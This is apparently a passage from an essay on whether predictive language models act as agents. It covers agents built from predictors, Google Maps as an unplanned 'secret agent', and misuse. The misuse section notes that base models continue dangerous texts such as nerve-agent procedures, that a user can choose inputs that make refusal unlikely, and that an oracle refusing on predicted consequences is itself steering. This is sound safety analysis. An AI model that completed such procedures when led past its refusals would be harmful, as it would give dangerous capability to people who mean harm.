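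A commenter on Barak's post agreed that training on prediction mostly produces intelligence without agency, but added that such a system is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition encourages people to do so. *LLMs as a planning overhang* similarly argues that tool-like language models are not a direct threat to humanity but will speed things up once agents arrive. The two sides agree that a predictor may not itself be an agent, and they expect people to build agents out of predictors.

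The change can also happen without anyone planning it. Gwern calls Google Maps a possible "secret agent" because Google presumably tests variations on its users and keeps those that increase use. Drivers follow the directions, traffic changes, and the results help decide which version Google keeps. Even if each version only scores routes, Google is selecting versions by their effects, which is a kind of training feedback.

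### Misuse

A model that predicts text well also predicts dangerous text well. If the input is the first half of a working procedure for making a nerve agent, the best prediction is the second half. Lowering the model's loss on chemistry texts makes its version more likely to work. Chat assistants often refuse such requests because developers have trained them to. A base model outputs a refusal only when that is a likely continuation, and a user can choose an input that makes it unlikely. Developers can remove such procedures from the training data, but a strong enough predictor might work out the missing steps from ordinary chemistry.

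Predictions can be used to do harm even when they contain no forbidden knowledge. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, Nick Bostrom warns that an oracle working as intended could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that the operator might use this power badly. He suggests that builders might make an oracle refuse to answer whenever it predicts that answering would be catastrophic. The oracle's outputs would then depend on their expected effects, so it would be steering, even if only by choosing when not to answer. A separate guardrail can block the answers instead and leave the predictor unchanged, but the output of the system as a whole would still depend on its expected consequences.
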